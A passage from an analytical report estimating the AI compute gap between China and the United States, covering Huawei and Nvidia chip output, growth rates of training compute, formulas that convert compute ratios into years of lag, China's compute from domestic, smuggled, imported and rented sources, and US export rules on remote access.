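Chinese chip designers could also hold a large share of their home market with a small output. Epoch AI credits Huawei with about 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute production, so 880,000 H100e from Huawei implies about 1.1 million from all Chinese designers, or about 5 percent of Nvidia's output. If that were half of all the AI compute that Chinese customers bought in 2026, the whole Chinese market would be 2.2 million H100e, less than a tenth of Nvidia's output.

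The brokerage Bernstein forecasts that China's domestic supply of AI chips will exceed demand by 2028, but that demand depends on what Chinese companies plan to spend. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expects the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire attributes low Chinese spending mainly to a lack of chips. If that is right, better supply would raise demand, and a surplus would be harder to reach than a fixed demand forecast implies. Even if Bernstein is right, Chinese output could still be only a few percent of Nvidia's.

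### The weakest inputs

For 2026, the most important uncertain number is the 750,000 950PRs. It comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, and these chips provide over 40 percent of Huawei's estimated compute. The amounts of stockpiled and smuggled memory are also uncertain, but changing any one input has a limited effect:

| Change to Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | Huawei's H100e | Share of Nvidia's compute |
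|---|---|---|
| None | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| Twice as much Chinese HBM | 1,000,000 | 4.3% |
| No Chinese HBM | 760,000 | 3.3% |
| Huawei received 70% of the stockpile, not 80% | 780,000 | 3.4% |
| No smuggled memory in 2025 or 2026 | 725,000 | 3.2% |
| Half as many 950PRs | 690,000 | 3.0% |
| All four reductions together | 315,000 | 1.4% |

Epoch AI's own upper limit for 2026 is 6 percent.

The 2028 result is less certain because it depends on products that don't exist yet. It is more sensitive to how much memory Nvidia puts in each Rubin Ultra than to any other input, including those about China. Early reports put this at 1,000 gigabytes, but Nvidia is now considering as little as 192 because HBM is scarce and expensive. If Nvidia used 1,000 gigabytes instead of the 256 that Epoch AI assumes, the same supply of memory would make only about a quarter as many chips, and the gap would shrink from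 100 to about 25. With 192 gigabytes, the gap would grow to about 130, provided TSMC could make the extra logic dies. Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 even at the extremes of its ranges.

CXMT's yield matters less than this. If CXMT matched its rivals' yields by 2028 and the lag disappeared, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would fall from 11-fold to about 5-fold, but Nvidia would still produce about 45 times as much compute as Huawei.

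The estimate of 1 percent also leaves out chips without HBM. Huawei seems to be planning more of these, since the 960PR has only a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth. Each 960PR would be equal to about one H100e. If Huawei made 1.5 million of them in 2028, twice its planned output of the 950PR in 2026, its total would rise from about 1 million H100e to 2.5 million, or about 2.5 percent of Nvidia's. So 2 to 3 percent is a better guess than 1 percent for Huawei's actual output in 2028, as long as SMIC can supply the logic dies.

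## How fast AI compute is growing, and what that does to the gap

The compute used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the total compute of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The faster compute grows, the fewer years behind a given shortage puts a developer. A developer with a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute is about two years behind at the faster rate and three and a half years behind at the slower one. The faster rate will probably fall towards the slower one within a few years, because training runs can't keep getting longer and the leading developers already use a large share of the world's chips.

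### The growth rates

Most of the current rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The run-length rate comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis of 38 models.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Compute of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |
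| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | no period given |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | since 2023 |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | 2.1 years | since 2020 |
| Compute of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 |

"Frontier" here means the five models with the most training compute at any time. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6× for annual growth in their training compute. Over five years, the low end makes a training run about 1,000 times larger and the high end nearly 7,800 times larger. The interval for growth in run length is 1.3× to 1.5×.

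The cost and performance figures roughly account for the growth in training compute. If a developer spends 3.5 times as much each year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, the compute used in its training run grows about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49). But performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most of the spending.

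The measured growth rate of chip sales depends on the starting year. Josh You's estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* starts in 2024, which leaves out the surge of 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention signs of a further slowdown since 2024 but say it is not statistically significant. The slowdown may only be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter, as Epoch AI notes.

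Luke Emberson earlier estimated, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that the total stock of AI compute had grown 3.3× a year since 2022. That estimate includes the 2023 surge and covers the whole stock rather than each quarter's additions. If sales keep growing at 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will also settle at about 2.5× a year.

The largest known data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the largest site in January 2028 would have the equivalent of about 6 million H100s, but the largest that Epoch AI expects by then, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. Gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so a much larger one due by early 2028 would probably be under construction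 already. The growth of single sites therefore seems to be slowing, although a developer can spread a training run over several sites.

### The largest known training run

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, according to Our World in Data, a research publication that charts the data. A competitor may therefore have used more compute to train a model without disclosing enough for an estimate.

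OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If these were Nvidia B200s doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of their peak speed, the run took:

9.4 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 5.2 million seconds, or 60 days

The run would have taken 121 days with 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI already has plans for 400,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. A run of the same length on that many chips would use nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

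Astra is large but below the trend. The previous record holder in Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The record therefore rose 1.9-fold in 14 months, whereas growth of 5× a year would have raised it 6.5-fold. Two estimates are weak evidence of a new trend, especially with so many models missing, but they are a reason to treat 5× a year as an average since 2020 rather than the current rate.

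The training compute of OpenAI's models has grown unevenly. Before GPT-5, each GPT generation used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Instead, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Astra reached about the size the pattern predicted, a year late. But Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The total compute used to develop a model can therefore increase even when the final training run is smaller.

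### How training runs outgrow the supply of chips

Training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year and chip sales by a factor of 2.5. Developers have made up the difference from other sources of growth, each of which is limited. Longer training runs account for a factor of 1.4 a year. The remaining factor of 5 / (2.5 × 1.4), or about 1.43, must come from giving the largest run a bigger share of the world's chips, using less precise numbers, or using the chips more efficiently.

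**Longer runs.** A developer that wants the best possible model on a fixed date gains computing time by starting earlier, but has to make do with older chips and algorithms. If it starts T years before the deadline, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, the value of the run is proportional to:

T × e^(−gT)

This is greatest when the length of the training run, T, equals 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year. The best length is therefore 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 14 months. A developer that trains for longer would do better to start later with improved technology.

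If training runs keep lengthening on trend, frontier developers will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, training compute would grow by 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6× a year, unless developers added chips faster. If Astra's run took 60 to 121 days, it was well short of the limit, and OpenAI could have gotten two to four times as much training compute from the same chips by running them for 8.6 months.

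**Training runs can grow by using a larger share of the available chips.** A hundred thousand B200s equal about 230,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in computing power. By the end of 2025, the industry had sold about 20 million H100e, so Astra's run occupied little more than 1 percent of the world's AI compute. That share could grow by 1.43× a year for more than a decade before it reached 100 percent. The developer's own supply is a tighter limit. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Astra's run would have taken about an eighth of them. OpenAI also needs chips for experiments and for its users.

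**Lower precision.** A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can double its training compute without buying more chips. This gain comes only once. Spread over four years, it adds about 19 percent a year to the growth of training compute. Moving from 8 to 4 bits could double compute again, but lower precision makes it harder to keep errors from building up during training.

### How much of the world's compute the leading developers use

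Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025, whether they owned or rented it:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
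| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100e. The developers' share of the world's compute depends on how quickly data centres install new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The five developers therefore used 38 percent of the total in the first case and 51 percent in the second. Recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and other cloud customers used the rest.

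Some of the five developers are increasing their compute faster than the world total is growing. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They double their share in 2.5 years and have about 80 percent within five. If all five developers grew that fast from a share of 38 percent, they would have all of the world's compute after about 3.4 years, in 2029, and could then grow no faster than the total.

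Spending on AI compute is also growing quickly. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending is growing 4× a year, compared with 3× for OpenAI. Part of the increase comes from higher prices rather than more computing power, as the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

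Once the leading developers use most of the chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total. For it to keep growing 4× a year, the whole industry would have to more than double its spending every year.

### From a ratio to a lag in years

Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor g every year, and the follower has 1/R as much. The leader had the follower's present amount some number of years ago, and since then its compute has grown R-fold. If that number is the lag, then g^lag = R, and taking logarithms gives:

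lag = ln(ratio) / ln(yearly growth)

If the ratio is 25 and compute grows 2.5× a year, the lag is ln 25 / ln 2.5 = 3.22 / 0.92, or 3.5 years. If compute grows 5× a year, the lag is 3.22 / 1.61, or 2 years.

| Ratio | Lag at 1.5× a year | Lag at 2.5× a year | Lag at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| 10 | 5.7 years | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
| 25 | 7.9 years | 3.5 years | 2.0 years |
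| 100 | 11.4 years | 5.0 years | 2.9 years |

The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so large changes in the ratio shift the lag modestly. If compute grows 2.5× a year, a follower that quadruples its compute relative to the leader's, from a hundredth to a twenty-fifth, shortens its lag by only a year and a half.

Converting a compute ratio into a lag in years requires the growth rate of the same quantity. Huawei's expected output of AI compute in 2026 is about a twenty-sixth of Nvidia's, which is a lag of 3.6 years at the 2.5× annual growth rate for chip sales. The 5× rate for training runs would be wrong here, because they have grown that fast partly by getting longer and using a larger share of the chips. The 3.6 years also assumes that sales have always grown 2.5× a year, but they grew sixfold in 2023. Counting back from the end of 2026, three years of 2.5× growth account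 for a factor of 15.6, and the faster growth of 2023 covers the remaining factor of 1.7 in about three months, which makes the lag 3.3 years.

The formula gives the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level depends on the follower's own growth rate. If the follower starts 25-fold behind and grows at 2× a year, it needs ln 25 / ln 2, or 4.6 years. If the leader meanwhile grows at 2.5× a year, the ratio between them rises by a quarter every year, to 76 after five years, and the lag given by the formula grows from 3.5 to 4.7 years.

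Catching up completely takes much longer. If the follower's compute grows 3× a year and the leader's grows 2.5×, the ratio between them narrows by a factor of only 1.2 each year. A follower starting with a 25th of the leader's compute would need almost 18 years to catch up.

### What slower growth does to the lag

A constant lag means a constant ratio only while the leader's growth is steady. If the leader's growth slows from 2.5× to 1.5× a year and the ratio stays at 25, the lag lengthens gradually, because at first it still covers some years of fast growth. Two years after the slowdown the lag would be 4.6 years, and after another six years it would reach its full length of 7.9 years.

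If the lag stays at 3.5 years instead, slower growth shrinks the ratio from 25 to about 4 (1.5^3.5). Whether the lag or the ratio stays constant depends on what holds the follower back. A follower tends to keep the same lag if it copies technology at a fixed delay, and the same ratio if it spends a fixed fraction of the leader's budget on equally good chips. Both partly apply to China, whose chip factories trail by several years and whose cloud companies spend less.

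The ceilings on training growth can be put into the formula one after another. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) supplies two assumptions for the slower cases. In its median scenario, investment in the largest training cluster reaches $200 billion by 2030 and then grows by only 20 percent a year. In its conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion. The table assumes that performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year and that slow growth has lasted for the whole lag:

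| Situation | Yearly growth of the largest runs | Lag for a ratio of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2020 | 5× | 2.0 years |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6× | 2.5 years |
| Runs grow only as fast as chip sales | 2.5× | 3.5 years |
| Spending grows by 20 percent a year | 1.8× | 5.5 years |
| Spending stops growing | 1.5× | 8.1 years |

A slowdown at the frontier therefore doesn't necessarily help the follower. It lowers the compute the follower needs to match the frontier by any given date, and a follower that keeps growing quickly will narrow the ratio between them. But if shortages of chips, money or electricity slow both sides equally, the ratio stays the same and the follower falls further behind in years.

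### Inference and reinforcement learning

Training compute covers only a model's final training run. Developers also need compute for experiments and for inference, which is running a finished model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and all research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments and other research instead of final runs. The size of the largest run therefore reflects only a small part of a developer's compute use.

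During reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from scored answers, chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do in inference. Their memory speed can therefore matter more than their peak arithmetic speed. A FLOP total for such a run doesn't include the time chips spend waiting for data, so two chips with the same H100e value may need very different amounts of time to complete it.

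Jason Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) addresses this problem with the Inference Performance Index, which adds memory and communication between chips to the usual measure of arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to data on chip sales. It finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. For each H100e, the chips could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

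Newer chips can improve much more at this work than their 8-bit speed implies. Nvidia's B300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, but it delivered 12 times the performance per dollar on a long agentic task, according to SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX*. The B300 used 4-bit numbers and the H100 used 8-bit numbers, so the result combines better hardware with a format the H100 doesn't support.

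If inference capacity kept growing at 4.6× a year, a 25-fold gap in that capacity would be a lag of 2.1 years. But one year's increase is not a trend, because a single new chip generation can account for much of it. The 26-fold difference in H100e also can't simply go into the formula with the new growth rate, because the ratio would be different for inference capacity. Huawei compares better with Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic, which would narrow the gap on the index, but Nvidia's speed advantage is larger at 4 bits than at 8, which would widen it.

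### Whether growth favours the leader or the follower

One argument in the leader's favour is that compute helps produce better models, which attract customers whose payments fund more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it signed several large contracts for additional chips that spring. Demand for inference also seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*. While that lasts, a developer with more chips can serve more customers. It can also run more experiments to improve its next model.

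The argument in the follower's favor is that each further gain in capability takes a much larger increase in compute. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Training compute has meanwhile grown exponentially, so each additional point takes more compute than the last.

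If training compute alone caused the rise, fivefold growth would be worth roughly 14 points, and a 25-fold shortage would put a follower 28 points behind. But algorithms also improve, and if they do so threefold a year, they raise effective growth from fivefold to 15-fold. A follower with the same algorithms and a twenty-fifth of the compute would then be ln 25 / ln 15, or 1.2 years, behind, which is about 17 points. Epoch AI's range of two- to sixfold algorithmic progress gives 13 to 20 points. For comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record with 174 points and GPT-6 Astra has 169.

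This estimate favours the follower by assuming that it gets the leader's algorithms immediately. If points depend on the logarithm of compute, a constant ratio of compute between the two sides gives a constant gap in points, however much compute both have. Diminishing returns therefore keep the gap from widening at a fixed ratio, but the follower still has to narrow the ratio or find better algorithms to catch up.

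The follower has a better chance of reaching a fixed level of capability. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a report that found the price had fallen faster than that of any other transformative technology. Within a year or two, a developer with far fewer chips may therefore be able to match what only the leader can do today.

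Broader price data suggest a slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected about 21,000 posted prices for AI services and adjusted them for model quality. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. That estimate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks: leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data shifts it by 0.49 log points a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models generate so much more text per task. A follower that wants to offer the newest kinds of reasoning and agents may therefore need many more chips even as each token gets cheaper.

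The side with less compute can partly make up for its shortage in training by concentrating its chips on one large run. If the leading side devotes 1 percent of its compute to its largest run and the trailing side devotes 10 percent, a 25-fold difference in total compute becomes a 2.5-fold difference between the runs. This leaves the trailing side with less compute for experiments and users. Concentration doesn't help with inference, because the amount of inference a side can run depends on its total number of chips. The more of their compute developers use for inference and reinforcement learning, the more the gap depends on each side's total chip supply, and the less it can be judged from the largest training run.

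## How much compute China has from all sources, and whether it suffices for frontier training

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could use roughly 2.8 million H100e of AI compute, about a seventh of the world's total. Chinese chip designers supplied a third of that. The rest came from legal imports, smuggling and rented data centres abroad. New US rules threaten the rented part. Chinese developers have enough compute to match the record training run of 2025, but Huawei's data centre at Horinger would need about six months to complete a run of that size.

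### Made in China, owned in China, used by Chinese companies

Published figures for China's share of AI compute range from 5 to 14 percent, mostly because they measure different things. Chinese companies own more chips than China makes because they also import them, and they use more than they own because they also rent chips in other countries.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most detailed count:

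| Source of the compute | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000, and Alibaba's chip unit is second with about 70,000. Chinese fabs did not produce all of this domestic share, since TSMC made many of Huawei's logic dies.

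Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. It counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to Chinese customers, and leaves out smuggled and rented ones. The same selection from ChinaTalk's figures gives a similar result, and each further category raises the share:

| What the count includes | H100e | Share of about 20 million worldwide |
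|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Other Chinese designers as well | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Smuggled chips as well | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Chips rented abroad as well | 2.84 million | 14% |

Epoch AI's other figure, that China has about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022, is based on customs records and domestic production. Customs records may include smuggled chips that are missing from sellers' accounts. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The two shares are therefore compatible, though they also cover different periods.

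There are two rough checks on the total. In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI companies need for their work and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The match is partly luck, because both methods have wide margins of error and Corvino admits to much guesswork. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million PFLOP/s at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is between the totals with and without smuggled chips.

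### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The first method starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Nearly nine tenths of this comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company, Megaspeed. Epoch AI then adjusts for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling. It assumes investigators have found about a quarter of the total, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent possible. The resulting median is 530,000 H100e. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by what each one sells, and gives 700,000.

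ChinaTalk's median is lower, at 452,000, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, each worth more than two H100s. Both estimates build on an earlier one by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, so they are not independent. They are also sensitive to single cases. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

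Using Epoch AI's median estimate, the total compute available to Chinese companies would be about 3 million H100e. But smuggled chips are probably less useful for training than the same number of legally bought chips. One dealer described orders of 200 or 300 chips, too few for a large training run, and Nvidia won't repair a cluster of smuggled chips.

### Legal sales, from the H20 to the H200

Nvidia could sell its A100 freely in China until October 2022. It then designed two slightly weaker chips for Chinese buyers, the A800 and H800, and sold nearly 240,000 of them before the United States banned these too a year later. Their successor, the H20, had about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, according to ChinaTalk. These count as 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), although an H20 may be better than an H100 at generating a model's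 answers.

In April 2025 the United States began to require a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. It relented in July, and Nvidia said it would resume deliveries, but Beijing then restricted imports. By October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero (Fortune, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, 2025).

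On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 and has more memory bandwidth. The chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Beijing again limited purchases. Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) relayed a report in early March that Nvidia had stopped making these chips. Less than two weeks later, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026), Huang said many customers had placed orders and production was restarting.

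Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July, although Washington had licensed more buyers (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company was reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware reported that this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them (*First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Nvidia was forecasting no data-centre revenue from China at the time (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

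The forecast was too low. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That is about 80,000 H200s, assuming a price of $30,000 each. These sales were only 2 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter. On 17 November Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China.

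McGuire argued that China almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Beijing's continued limits on purchases after Washington approved the H200 weaken that argument. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's study of the Chinese debate, describes a widespread worry that H200s would leave Chinese AI dependent on a supply that Washington can cut off at will.

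### Two forecasts that assumed large H200 sales

Grunewald expected China to acquire compute equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or roughly 800,000 H100e, with about 60 percent coming from legally imported H200s and about 25 percent from domestically made Ascends. That implies 480,000 H200s, six times the roughly 80,000 that Nvidia seems to have sold in its third quarter, when most deliveries took place. It also implies only 200,000 H100e of Ascends, whereas Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 in 2026. Grunewald thought a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit Huawei's production, but Huawei partly avoided the shortage by making a chip that uses slower memory.

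These errors partly cancel out. Huawei's expected output and the H200s add up to 960,000 H100e, well within Grunewald's range of 375,000 to 1.5 million, although smuggled chips and those from other Chinese designers would raise the total. The forecast was much less accurate about where the compute would come from. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) projects that Chinese designers will take nearly 90 percent of the country's market for high-end AI chips this year.

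McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute that year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would give each company 750,000, enough for a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest of late 2025. Such a data centre would now have half the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, but the three million chips would still have more than doubled the compute available to Chinese companies.

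Large sales would also have narrowed the gap by reducing the supply of chips to American customers. The think tank IFP argued that H200s for China would use scarce wafers, memory and packaging that would otherwise almost certainly go into those customers' chips.

### Renting chips abroad

Rented capacity is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. ChinaTalk's simulation adds projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, estimates for other regions and an allowance for undiscovered deals. American cloud companies declined to say what share of their chips serves Chinese customers.

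ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems wrong, because chips exchange data mostly with one another during training, so their distance from the developer matters little. A reader of the article made the same objection and thought Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were a more likely obstacle. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, though it doesn't say what the signs are. An export lawyer it quotes thinks the training may have taken place outside China.

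Renting was generally legal until November 2026. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, then issued a rule to stop companies from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. It took effect on 19 November. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 1,980 × 8, or 15,840, so the limit is roughly:

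12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 760 H100s

The rule counts linked data centres as one. To keep renting a million H100e without licences, Chinese companies would have to spread their work over about 1,350 separate sites, none of them large enough for frontier training. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

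The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News. At about $16,000 per H100e, that would buy 2.8 to 3.9 million H100e, as much as Chinese companies had from all sources at the end of 2025. Some of those chips would have served other customers in the five countries, but on this estimate, overseas capacity for Chinese companies seemed about to grow quickly.

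It is less clear how much the rule will reduce the compute they already rent. Morrison Foerster considers some of the agency's claims about existing data centres legally contestable, and the government can still grant licences. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that President Trump left on the day of the announcement for a trip to Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. Chip controls have changed several times during talks between the two governments. Members of Congress are pressing for stricter controls, and the House has already passed a bill on remote access.

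### What one large data centre can train

A national total is a poor guide to training capacity, because a developer needs many chips that it controls and can connect with a fast network. China's 2.8 million H100e belong to many owners in several countries. If one Chinese company could devote a tenth of them to a single run, it could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, in 52 days.

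Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a more realistic test. Epoch AI tracks it with satellite images, in which moving cooling fans show that a building is in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that three buildings with Ascend 910B and 910C chips hold 81,000 H100e, with a combined 8-bit speed of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40 percent of that speed, Grok 4's compute would take:

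5 × 10²⁶ / (1.6 × 10²⁰ × 0.4) ≈ 7.8 million seconds, or 90 days

This is too optimistic, because the 910C's 8-bit speed is only an assumption. With 16-bit numbers, the run would take 181 days, or six months. At 30 percent of peak speed, which Cunningham assumed for Meituan's run on Chinese chips, it would take eight months.

| Site | H100e | Days for Grok 4's compute | Days for GPT-6 Astra's compute |
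|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 181 | 340 |
| VNET's site in Ulanqab, October 2026 | 123,000 | 119 | 223 |
| The same site, planned for late 2027 | 388,000 | 38 | 71 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 10 | 18 |

All four rows assume 16-bit numbers and 40 percent of peak speed. The second site, also in Inner Mongolia, belongs to the data-centre company VNET. Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may be using it (*VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, 2026).

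Horinger's 81,000 H100 equivalents are about 5 percent of Colossus 2's 1.5 million. Epoch AI gives the share as 7 percent, which matches the 104,000 that Horinger should have when another building opens in late December. Epoch AI expects only one more building after that by early 2028, which would bring Horinger to 141,000, less than 4 percent of what Meta's Hyperion should have by then.

Chinese developers have the hardware for a run of Grok 4's size. Matching GPT-6 Astra's compute would be difficult, since the run would take 340 days, well past the best length of 8.6 months. VNET's expansion would make such a run easily feasible in late 2027, and DeepSeek's planned site, also in Ulanqab, could start partial operation around the same time, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. But the leaders' training runs will grow too.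 OpenAI's planned 400,000 GPUs would allow a run of nearly 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take VNET's enlarged site about ten months.

### How a compute gap becomes a gap in models

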